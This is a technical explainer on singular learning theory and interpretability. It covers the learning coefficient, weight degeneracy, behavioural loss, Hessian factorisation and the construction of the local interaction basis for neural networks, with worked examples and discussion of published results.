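| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss region | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | disc of area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, where $w_2$ has no effect | strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |

In these examples, a weight adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ if the loss rises quadratically with it, 1/4 if the loss rises as its fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't depend on it. If $N_{\text{free}}$ of a network's $N$ weights can vary without changing the loss, and the loss is quadratic in the rest, then $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(N - N_{\text{free}})$. So $2\lambda$ works as a count of the weights that affect the loss, and a lower $\lambda$ means more degeneracy.

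### Whether training favours degenerate solutions

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models like neural networks. A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a probability and updates the probabilities on the data. After $n$ examples, the probability of the region around a minimum is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

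$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

and $L$ is the average loss at the minimum. If two minima have the same loss, the more degenerate one wins. With a million examples, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 makes a region a million times more probable. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as determining which algorithm the learner favours among solutions with equal loss.

If the losses differ, the more probable solution depends on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 nats higher than solution B, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 10. A is more probable up to about 117,000 examples, after which B is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same trade-off to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

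Language models are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent follows a single path through the landscape, and nobody has proved that it ends up in the regions a Bayesian learner would prefer. A simpler reason to expect some bias towards degeneracy is that degenerate solutions take up more space. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) study networks wider than their task requires. Such a network can contain two copies of a neuron, and splitting the neuron's outgoing weights between them in any proportion leaves the output unchanged, which creates flat directions. They prove that, once a network is wide enough, widening it further makes random initial weights more likely to fall within a given distance of a perfect solution. However, this doesn't show that gradient descent ends at the most degenerate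 of the solutions it could reach.

The main experimental evidence comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into five stages. In four of the stages they found a matching change in the model. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then, over two stages, formed the attention heads that perform induction. They also found five stages in a smaller transformer trained on linear regression problems. In two late stages of that run, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, and the model came to read its prediction from a handful of dimensions of the residual stream. The estimated $\lambda$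 fell sharply over the same period, and they conjecture that these changes explain part of the fall.

These results show that degeneracy and structure change together, but not that one causes the other. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), drops "Drives" from the title and calls the finding "suggestive evidence". Hoogland and colleagues also say that existing theories don't fully explain the stages in which $\lambda$ falls. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers have matched changes in $\lambda$ to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict a transition.

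The estimates may also be unreliable in larger models. The standard method samples random weights near the trained ones and averages their loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tried it on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate partly described networks that compute something different from the trained model.

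### Behavioural loss and the effective parameter count

For interpretability, we want to count the ways to change the weights without changing the function, and $\lambda$ isn't quite that count. A network that gets one question right and another wrong can have the same average loss as a network with the opposite results. $\lambda$ may then include changes to the weights that move between these networks, although they compute different functions. Also, the theory defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum, and researchers often stop training before the network reaches one.

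Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which measures how far the outputs move from those of the trained network. If $\theta^*$ is the trained setting of the weights and $F_\theta(x)$ is the output for input $x$, then

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert F_\theta(x) - F_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

The trained weights are a minimum of the behavioural loss by definition, and any other weights with zero loss give the same output on every input in the dataset. For language models, the paper suggests using the KL divergence instead of the squared distance.

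This gives a better count, but one less directly connected to training, because the result about Bayesian learning concerns the training loss. Keeping every output fixed is stricter than keeping the average loss fixed, so the behavioural coefficient $\lambda_B$ is at least as large as the ordinary coefficient $\lambda$. Training could therefore favour a solution with a low $\lambda$ and a high $\lambda_B$, if most of the parameter changes that preserve its loss also change its outputs.

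Bushnaq and colleagues also want to count weights that are nearly free, since few weights in a real network have exactly zero effect. Instead of taking the limit $\epsilon \to 0$, they evaluate the slope at a chosen tolerance and define the effective parameter count as

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\epsilon).$$

The answer now depends on the tolerance. Their example has one weight and the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. If $w$ is the positive value at which the loss equals $\epsilon$, the volume is $2w$, and differentiating gives

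$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \frac{c^2 + w^2}{2c^2 + 4w^2}.$$

This is close to 1/2 when $w$ is much smaller than $c$, and close to 1/4 when $w$ is much larger. The two terms of the loss are equal at $w = c$, where each is $c^4$ and $\lambda$ is 1/3. For $c = 0.1$, the weight therefore counts as nearly one parameter at tolerances far below 0.0001, and as about half a parameter far above that. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as $\epsilon \approx c^{1/4}$, which would be 0.56 here. This seems to be a slip for $c^4$.)

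The tolerance would have a natural value if the weights of real networks split into those that clearly matter and those that clearly don't, with few in between. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B. They computed the curvature of the loss for each attention head and MLP, and counted the directions above a threshold. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 raised the count roughly 16-fold, with no sign of levelling off. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, someone comparing networks trained from different random starts could use the typical difference between them.

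### Linear dependence and free weights

The next step of the argument identifies where the freedom comes from. Take one layer that computes $p = Wf$ from the activations $f$, and let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to $p$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = J_{ki}\, f_j ,$$

so the gradient for each weight is a Jacobian entry times an activation. If we change $W$ by a small matrix $D$, the output changes by about $JDf$, and to second order the behavioural loss is

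$$L_B \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,D\,f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The second-derivative term in this Hessian is zero because it is weighted by the behavioural errors, which are all zero at the trained weights. A change $D$ therefore has zero curvature exactly when $J(x)Df(x) = 0$ for every input.

Suppose the layer has four inputs and three outputs, so $W$ has 12 weights, and $f_4 = f_1 + f_2$ on all the data. For any output, we can add $t$ to the weights on $f_1$ and $f_2$ and subtract $t$ from the weight on $f_4$, which changes the output by $t(f_1 + f_2 - f_4) = 0$. Each of the three outputs therefore gives an independent free direction, leaving at most nine of the 12 dimensions of weight space that affect the outputs. In general, each independent linear dependence among the activations gives one free direction per output.

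A dependence among the Jacobians also gives free directions. Suppose the later layers use $p_3$ and the sum $p_1 + p_2$, but never $p_1$ or $p_2$ separately. Then adding $t$ to the weight from any input to $p_1$ and subtracting $t$ from the weight from that input to $p_2$ leaves the sum unchanged. With four inputs, this gives four free directions. If the layer has both dependences, one free direction belongs to both sets, so the total is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The other six directions correspond to the pairings of the three independent inputs with the two output combinations that the later layers use.

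Exact dependences are rare, but near-dependences have a similar effect. If an activation has a typical size of 1 and the output is equally sensitive to all of $p$, a tolerance of 0.0001 might let us change the weight that multiplies it by 0.01. If the typical size is only 0.001, we can change the weight by 10, so it is effectively unconstrained.

These dependences hold on a particular dataset, and the weights might matter for inputs outside it. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that most training includes weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero unless shrinking them would raise the loss. In the example, weight decay would remove the part of each row of $W$ that responds to $f_1 + f_2 - f_4$, so varying a new input along this direction would not change the trained layer's output. This is plausible if training runs long enough, but they don't measure it.

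The idea had appeared earlier on the Alignment Forum. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, took the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights for each input, and showed that linear dependence among these gradients gives a low-rank Hessian and a flat region around the minimum. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, connected this to features. Much of the interest at the time was in using the Hessian to predict how well a network generalises, which a later post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, describes as mostly out of fashion. The results about linear dependence don't rely on the Hessian predicting generalisation, because they concern which weights affect the outputs on the data.

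### Zero curvature without freedom

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian doesn't guarantee that we can move along its eigenvector without changing the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example $L = w_1^2 w_2^2$ at the point (0, 0). Every second derivative is zero there, so both weights appear to be free. We can change either one alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The settings with zero loss form a cross rather than a plane, and the effective parameter count is 1, although the Hessian has rank 0. Counting zero eigenvalues can therefore overstate the freedom, and half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on $\lambda$.

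The objection doesn't apply to dependence among activations. In the example with $f_4 = f_1 + f_2$, the layer's output stays exactly the same however far we move along any combination of the free directions. The objection can apply to dependence among Jacobians, because a Jacobian describes only small changes. Suppose the network's output is $p_1 + p_2^2$ and the weights feeding $p_2$ are all zero. The Jacobian with respect to $p_2$ is zero on all the data, but changing one of these weights by $t$ changes the output in proportion to $t^2$ and raises the loss in proportion to $t^4$. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, some of the free directions they derive from Jacobians may not be real.

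Ji and colleagues prove that the count is exact if the matrix of derivatives of the network's predictions with respect to its weights has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of the trained weights. $\lambda$ is then half that rank. In the example of the cross, the rank is 0 at the centre and 1 at nearly every point around it, so the condition fails.

They also measured the size of the higher-order terms in Pythia-1B. For weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions, the fourth-order correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate based on curvature, which supports using the Hessian for small changes. However, they changed one attention head or MLP at a time, so the measurement would miss conflicts between free directions in different components. In their small regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that statistics of the Hessian didn't show the clear stage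 boundaries that estimates of $\lambda$ did. One possible explanation is that the random draws used to estimate $\lambda$ reached further from the trained weights, where curvature predicts the loss less accurately.

### Splitting the Hessian into two parts

So far, the argument has been about weights. To get directions in activation space, Bushnaq and colleagues approximate the Hessian. For a single layer, its exact entries are

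$$H_{ij,\,i'j'} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'}\,\big[J^{\top}J\big]_{ii'} .$$

They replace this average of a product by a product of averages, and ignore the entries that link weights in different layers:

$$H_{ij,\,i'j'} \approx 2\,G_{jj'}K_{ii'}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x ff^{\top}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J^{\top}J .$$

$G$ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's input activations. $K$ is the averaged Jacobian product for the values the layer computes, or the Fisher information if the behavioural loss is the KL divergence. If $a$ and $b$ are eigenvectors of $G$ and $K$ with eigenvalues $g$ and $k$, then the weight change $ba^{\top}$ is an eigenvector of the approximate Hessian with eigenvalue $2gk$. Such a weight change therefore matters to the extent that the activations are large along $a$ and the model's output is sensitive to changes along $b$.

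The approximation also makes the problem much smaller. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream through a matrix of about 2.4 million weights. The exact Hessian for this matrix has about 5.6 trillion entries, while $G$ and $K$ together have about 10 million.

The first assumption fails when the network uses different activations in different contexts. Suppose that in half the contexts only $f_1$ is active and only $p_1$ affects the output, while in the other half only $f_2$ is active and only $p_2$ affects the output. Then the weights from $f_1$ to $p_2$ and from $f_2$ to $p_1$ can change without affecting the output. But $G$ and $K$ are both multiples of the identity, so the approximation assigns the same positive curvature to all four weights, including these two.

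The approximation can also understate the importance of rare features. If an activation and the output's sensitivity to it are both 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, the average of their product is 0.01, but the product of their averages is 0.0001, which is 100 times too small. This could be a serious problem in language models if many of their features are relevant only to certain kinds of text. If $g$ or $k$ is zero, the true curvature is also zero, so any direction that is exactly flat under the approximation is truly flat, though the approximation can miss other flat directions.

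Under the second assumption, we miss freedoms that involve several layers. If a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, we can double one weight and halve the other without changing the output. Changing only one of them does change the output, so we can't find this freedom with a layer-by-layer approximation. Transformers have many such pairs, since each attention head multiplies its value matrix by its output matrix.

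Bushnaq and colleagues call both assumptions strong, but defend them by noting that James Martens and Roger Grosse tested them on small networks and used them to build a practical approximation for training. But an approximation can speed up training without identifying individual eigenvectors accurately, and interpretability requires accurate eigenvectors.

### Synchronised neurons and modules

Bushnaq and colleagues identify another source of freedom in what they call synchronised neurons, which are active on exactly the same inputs. Suppose two ReLU neurons have preactivations $p_1$ and $p_2$ that always have the same sign, and the next layer computes $a_1p_1 + a_2p_2$ when they are active. We can replace $p_1$ with $p_1 + tp_2$, for any positive $t$, and $a_2$ with $a_2 - ta_1$. The extra terms cancel, and the neurons still switch on and off together. A block of $s$ synchronised neurons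 has up to $s^2$ such freedoms, compared with $s$ for unrelated neurons, which we can only rescale. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have similar freedoms. The interaction basis doesn't remove this kind of degeneracy.

They also argue that training should favour modular networks, whose parts interact weakly. If two parts don't interact, using a freedom in one can't remove a freedom in the other, so the freedoms add up. If the parts do interact, their freedoms may conflict, as in the example of the cross. Based on this, they propose a way to score the connections between modules. A connection of strength $w$ counts as

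$$1 - 2\,\frac{\log w}{\log \epsilon}$$

of a full connection. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a connection of strength 1 counts fully, one of strength 0.1 counts half, and one of strength 0.01 or less doesn't count. Searching for the division of the network with the lowest total is then a way to look for modules.

This part of the argument is the most speculative. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it leaves out freedoms that involve changing the connections, and that there might be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones. A result from Ji and colleagues also counts against it. If the loss is purely quadratic, the estimate of $\lambda$ for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members, and the two are equal only if the members are uncoupled. So if we hold the curvature within each part fixed, coupling can only lower the effective parameter count. Freedoms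 conflict only through higher-order terms, which were tiny in the changes to single components that Ji and colleagues measured. For eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum.

### From less redundancy to interpretable directions

Removing redundancy can make a network simpler. In the example with $f_4 = f_1 + f_2$, we can add each weight on $f_4$ to the corresponding weights on $f_1$ and $f_2$, then set the weight on $f_4$ to zero. The layer then computes the same outputs with nine connections instead of 12. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a general version of this result for fully connected ReLU networks. For every degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, they can find a representation in which at least one more pair of directions in adjacent layers doesn't interact. But they only conjecture that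 people will find such a representation easier to interpret.

The main gap is that we can use redundancy to decide what to discard, but not how to divide up what remains. We could instead have written $f_1$ as $f_4 - f_2$ and dropped $f_1$, which also leaves nine connections. If $f_1$ meant "noun", $f_2$ meant "verb" and $f_4$ meant "noun or verb", these choices would give different accounts of the same layer. More generally, discarding the unused directions leaves a subspace with infinitely many possible bases. Choosing the interaction basis from among them takes a further rule, and Bushnaq and colleagues can show only for linear layers that their rule separates the interactions.

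There may also be few directions to discard, since Salfati found that GPT-2 relies even on those that together account for a tiny share of the variance.

Superposition is another difficulty, because the degeneracy argument leads to a search for at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, and preferably fewer. Apollo Research, where the work was done, wrote in a forum post that it deliberately left superposition out, partly to make a different bet from other researchers. A reader replied that the two ideas are logically consistent, because the best basis for the weights could be small while the best one for the activations is large, but that this would require a special and possibly fragile relationship with the data. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a method without their independence assumptions might need more directions than dimensions.

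Ji and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the loss matches a mechanism they had identified independently. Using interventions, they found that 26 of the 144 attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B help it close nested brackets. At the end of training, estimates of $\lambda$ ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as the effect of deleting each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the mechanism, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's Fisher information tracked changes in the effect of deleting it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, at 0.50, when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across all components. Much of the correlation therefore reflects a trend in the whole model.

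These results concern whole components rather than directions. Ji and colleagues also found a meaningful 24-dimensional subspace that encodes the currently open brackets, but they found it by fitting it to the known contents of the bracket sequence, not from curvature. Deleting the subspace from the outputs of the components that write it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

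Whether high-curvature directions match meaningful features is also an open question in the theory of training. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) use a simplified learner to explain why the best learning rate changes with the complexity of the training text. The learner has one weight for each predictive feature, and the features don't interfere with each other's effects on the output, so the top eigenvectors of the Hessian are the strongest features by construction. To apply the explanation to a transformer, Das and colleagues have to hypothesize that its top eigenvectors also line up approximately with predictive features. They point out that a transformer can rotate or mix its features and can add high-curvature directions unrelated to them. Their Hessian is also with respect to weights, so even if the hypothesis is true, researchers would still need something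 like the two-part approximation to draw conclusions about directions in the residual stream.

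## How the interaction basis is built

The interaction basis is a set of directions in activation space built from the two parts of the Hessian approximation, the activation part $G$ and the Jacobian part $K$. Because $K$ concerns the values $Wf$ that a layer computes, Bushnaq and colleagues use the weights to convert it to $M = W^{\top}KW$, the averaged Jacobian product for the input activations $f$. They then look for a basis in which $G$ and $M$ are both diagonal. In this basis, activations along different directions are uncorrelated, and the output changes that the directions cause are, on average, at right angles to each other.

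A rotation of the coordinates can make either matrix diagonal but usually not both, because they have different eigenvectors. To make both diagonal, we first stretch the coordinates until $G$ becomes the identity matrix. Rotation leaves the identity unchanged, so we can then rotate the coordinates to make $M$ diagonal.

### The algorithm

In their companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the version they ran on real networks, the local interaction basis (LIB). It works through the layers from last to first. For every layer except the last, the steps are:

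1. Centre the activations $f$ by subtracting their mean $\bar f$ over the dataset.
2. Rotate to the principal components. If the covariance is $G = U^{\top}DU$, the rows of $U$ are the components and the diagonal of $D$ holds their variances.
3. Drop the components whose variance is almost zero (below $10^{-15}$ by default).
4. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation, so that they all have variance 1. Call the result $\tilde f$.
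5. For every token, compute the Jacobian $J$ of the next layer's LIB coordinates with respect to $\tilde f$, and average $J^{\top}J$ over the data to get $M$.
6. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $M = V^{\top}\Lambda V$.
7. Drop the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is almost zero.
8. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The complete transformation is

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\,(f - \bar f).$$

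(The main text of the earlier paper prints the same exponent for both rescalings, although the first has to divide and the second has to multiply, as in that paper's own appendix.)

After step 4, every coordinate has variance 1, so the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures the effect of a typical variation along direction $i$ rather than of a step of fixed length. It equals the direction's variance times its sensitivity. Step 8 only rescales the directions. Each coordinate $\hat f_i$ then has variance $\lambda_i$ and sensitivity 1, so its variance in the final activations measures the direction's importance.

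The last layer gets only steps 1 and 2, because there is no later layer to supply $M$. The rescaling is left out by choice, because giving every output component variance 1 would make a component that hardly varies count as much as the largest one.

The global form of the interaction basis came first and differs only in step 5, where it uses the Jacobian of the last layer's coordinates instead of the next layer's. The local form gets information about the last layer indirectly, through step 8. Because the next layer's important coordinates are longer, their gradients contribute more to $M$, and importance passes back one layer at a time. A direction that the next layer copies forward but no later layer uses gets an eigenvalue of zero.

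The two forms can give different results when layers behave differently in different contexts. Suppose a direction affects some coordinate of the next layer on 1% of tokens, and that coordinate affects the output only on the other 99%. The direction has no effect on the output, so the global form drops it, but the local form keeps it because it uses only the coordinate's average importance. Bushnaq and colleagues found the two forms similar and preferred the local one because it takes less compute. On one transformer trained on modular addition, the global form needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, while the local form needed 133 and 82.

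### An example with three directions

Suppose an activation has three uncorrelated coordinates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the next and final layer computes $0.1a$, $2b$ and $7.07c$. Each coordinate's sensitivity is the square of its slope.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity | 0.01 | 4 | 50 |
| Variance × sensitivity | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

PCA ranks $a$ first, sensitivity alone ranks $c$ first, and the interaction basis ranks $b$ first. In step 4, we divide $a$ by 10, $b$ by 1 and $c$ by 0.1. In the new units, the slopes are 1, 2 and 0.707, so $M$ is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 0.5. Multiplying the rescaled coordinates by the square roots of these entries gives $0.1a$, $2b$ and $7.07c$, which equal the next layer's outputs.

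The example also shows why the threshold in step 3 has to be tiny. That step discards directions based on their variance alone, so a threshold of 0.1 would discard $c$, which matters half as much as $a$. If the sensitivity along $c$ were 50,000 instead of 50, the same threshold would discard the most important of the three directions.

Here the algorithm only reorders the principal components, but usually it mixes them as well. Keep $a$ and $b$ with the same variances, and let the next layer compute $0.1a + b$ and $0.05a - 0.5b$ instead. With $a' = a/10$, these are $a' + b$ and $(a' - b)/2$, so

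$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are the diagonals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, and the final coordinates are again the two outputs.

The new directions are not at right angles in the original coordinates, so reading a coordinate and changing it alone require different vectors, whereas PCA uses the same vector for both. To read the first coordinate, we take the dot product of the activation with $(0.1, 1)$, which is mostly $b$. To raise that coordinate by 1 and leave the second unchanged, we add $(5, 0.5)$, which is mostly $a$. Adding $(0.1, 1)$ instead would raise the first coordinate by 1.01 but also lower the second by about 0.5. A researcher who labels a direction using the vector that reads it therefore has to test the label by adding the other vector.

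### The same construction in engineering

Engineers use almost the same method to replace a slow simulation with a smaller, faster one. In some fluid flows, disturbances with very little variance can strongly affect what happens later. A simplified model based on PCA tends to leave these disturbances out and then makes poor forecasts. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) instead compute one covariance matrix for the system's states and another for the gradients of its future outputs, and choose coordinates in which the two matrices are equal and diagonal. The directions are the same as those of the interaction basis, but the scaling differs. Each coordinate's variance and sensitivity are both $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, whereas in the interaction basis they are $\lambda_i$ and 1. The approach extends balanced truncation, which Moore introduced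 for linear control systems.

This literature includes an error guarantee that the interpretability papers don't state. If the activations are Gaussian and we keep only the top $r$ directions of the basis, the best prediction of the output from those directions has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Otto and colleagues also show that no other choice of $r$ dimensions gives a smaller bound. In the three-direction example with $r = 1$, keeping $b$ gives an error of 1.5, compared with 4.5 for PCA's choice, $a$, and 5 for the most sensitive direction, $c$. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018), which introduced the bound that Otto and colleagues build on, shows that the corresponding bound for PCA is looser.

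The guarantee is only suggestive for language models because their activations aren't Gaussian, although Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for many other distributions. Like the degeneracy argument, it also gives no reason to prefer one basis for the subspace we keep, since every basis for that subspace gives the same error.

### Why the coordinates don't matter

The product of the covariance and a sensitivity matrix keeps its eigenvalues when we change coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the interaction basis itself. Suppose again that we switch to coordinates $f' = Rf$, for an invertible $R$, and adjust the next layer to match. Let $\tilde f$ and $\tilde f'$ be the activations after step 4 in the two descriptions. Each is a linear function of the other, so $\tilde f' = Q\tilde f$ for some matrix $Q$. Both have the identity as their covariance,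 which means that

$$I = Q\,I\,Q^{\top} = QQ^{\top},$$

so $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The Jacobian becomes $JQ^{\top}$ and $M$ becomes $QMQ^{\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues as before and eigenvectors turned by $Q$. Step 6 therefore uses $VQ^{\top}$ instead of $V$, and

$$\hat f' = \Lambda^{1/2}\,VQ^{\top}\,Q\tilde f = \Lambda^{1/2}V\tilde f = \hat f.$$

Every token gets the same values in both descriptions. In the three-direction example, we could measure $c$ in units 100 times smaller. Its variance would rise from 0.01 to 100, tying it with $a$ for first place in PCA. Its sensitivity would fall from 50 to 0.005, moving it from first to last in the sensitivity ranking. The product of variance and sensitivity would still be 0.5.

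There are some exceptions. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, as in PCA. Equal or nearly equal eigenvalues leave their eigenvectors unstable, as with any sensitivity matrix. The last layer skips step 4, so stretching its coordinates changes its principal components and how much each output counts in $M$ for all earlier layers. The basis therefore depends on which activations researchers treat as the last layer, and on the units of those activations.

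### Linear networks

If every layer is only a matrix multiplication, we can work out the interaction basis exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues show that building it amounts to a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

The proof goes backwards from the last layer. Assume that the next layer's coordinates, $\hat f^{\text{next}}$, are the principal components of the network's output, with variances $\lambda_i$. This is true by construction when the next layer is the last one. Because everything is linear, $\hat f^{\text{next}} = A\tilde f$ for some matrix $A$. The covariance of $\tilde f$ is the identity, so the covariance of $\hat f^{\text{next}}$ is $AA^{\top}$, which has to be the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of the variances. The rows of $A$ are therefore at right angles, with lengths $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so we can write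 $A = \Lambda^{1/2}V$, where the rows of $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Then

$$M = A^{\top}A = V^{\top}\Lambda V, \qquad \hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}V\tilde f = A\tilde f = \hat f^{\text{next}}.$$

This layer's coordinates are thus also the principal components of the output, excluding any that never vary. The same argument applies to the previous layer. Each direction connects to one direction in the next layer, with weight 1. Between two layers of width 768, this reduces about 590,000 connections to at most 768. The global form gives the same result.

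This is a useful check on the algorithm, but a network of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, so it has no intermediate computation for the method to disentangle.

### What nonlinear layers change

In a nonlinear network, the singular value decomposition of one token's Jacobian gives one-to-one connections for that token, but the same basis has to work for every token. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stack the Jacobians from all tokens into one tall matrix and decompose that, which amounts to diagonalising $M$. They call this choice a guess, inspired by methods for decomposing tables with more than two dimensions, and say they haven't proved that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

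A small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes two Gaussian quantities, $x$ and $t$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The next layer, again the last, computes $x^2$ and $t^2$. If we use $x$ and $t$ as the input coordinates and keep the outputs as they are, the only interactions are from $x$ to $x^2$ and from $t$ to $t^2$.

LIB gives a different answer. The two outputs have equal variance and a positive correlation, so their principal components are proportional to $x^2 + t^2$ and $x^2 - t^2$. The eigenvectors of $M$ give input coordinates proportional to $x + t$ and $x - t$. Since

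$$x^2 + t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x+t)^2 + (x-t)^2\big], \qquad x^2 - t^2 = (x+t)(x-t),$$

each output now depends on both inputs, which makes four interactions instead of two. If $x$ and $t$ were channels with separate meanings, LIB would have blended them at both ends. The basis depends only on averages of products of two activations or two gradients, and in this case those averages don't contain enough information to separate $x$ from $t$.

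### Fitting a transformer into the algorithm

The algorithm requires each layer's activations to be a function of only the previous layer's activations. A transformer doesn't naturally have this form, because the residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the transformer, without changing what it computes, by joining everything that runs in parallel at each depth into one long vector and having each layer pass the residual stream on. Just before an attention layer, for example, the vector contains both the residual stream and the normalised copy that the attention heads read. A direction that LIB finds can combine coordinates from both, so it isn't always a direction in the residual stream alone.

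Attention also moves information between token positions. The covariance in step 2 treats every position as another data point. In step 5, the sum in $M$ runs over every pair of positions, one for the activation that changes and one for the activation that responds. Researchers can estimate this sum with random probes. All positions in a layer share one basis.

Layer norm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Every input affects the divisor and the divisor affects every output, so a graph of the interactions would connect every input to every output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the operation in two. The first part computes the variance and appends it to the vector as an extra coordinate, and the second divides by its square root. They leave this coordinate out of the rotations. In the simplest case,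 each direction then has a handful of connections instead of hundreds, mainly to its own continuation and to the variance. The split makes the graph sparser in any basis, so this added sparsity isn't evidence for LIB.

The method also adds a coordinate that always equals 1 and moves the bias vectors into the weight matrices that multiply it. Each layer then outputs zero when its whole input is zero, and subtracting the mean in step 1 becomes a matrix multiplication. The constant coordinate stays out of the rotations too.

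### From a basis to an interaction graph

Once every layer has a basis, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each direction and an edge between each pair of directions in adjacent layers. They calculate the strength of an edge with integrated gradients, a method for dividing up responsibility for an output among its inputs. Let $F_i$ be the function that gives coordinate $i$ of the next layer. For one token, the share of coordinate $j$ is

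$$A_{ij} = \hat f_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \hat f_j}\big(\alpha \hat f\big)\,d\alpha .$$

We scale the activation vector up from zero to its actual value, average the gradient along the way, and multiply each coordinate by its average gradient. If $F = \hat f_1\hat f_2$ and the coordinates are 2 and 3, the output is 6 and each coordinate gets a share of 3. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient at the end point would give 6 to each, or 12 in total. For a layer of ReLUs, the gradient is the same all along the line once the biases are included in the weights, so a single gradient is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues also use this shortcut for smoother activation functions, where it is only approximate.

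They chose integrated gradients because, by their account, it is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. One is completeness, which means that the shares add up to the change in the output. Another is that the method behaves consistently when we change coordinates, which matters for comparing bases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe counterexamples to the original argument for uniqueness, then prove uniqueness from several other sets of axioms. The method is therefore a principled choice for anyone who accepts one of those sets. There is still no agreed way to choose the starting point, which is zero here, and a different one would generally give different edges.

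To get one number for the whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square of the shares over all tokens, so that positive and negative shares don't cancel. But for attention layers, they add up the contributions from all source positions before squaring, so contributions of +1 from one position and −1 from another still cancel. The averaged strengths no longer add up to the change in the output. In a linear network, the graph consists of separate chains, and every edge in chain $i$ has strength $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. In the three-direction example, the strengths for $b$, $a$ and $c$ are 2, 1 and 0.71.

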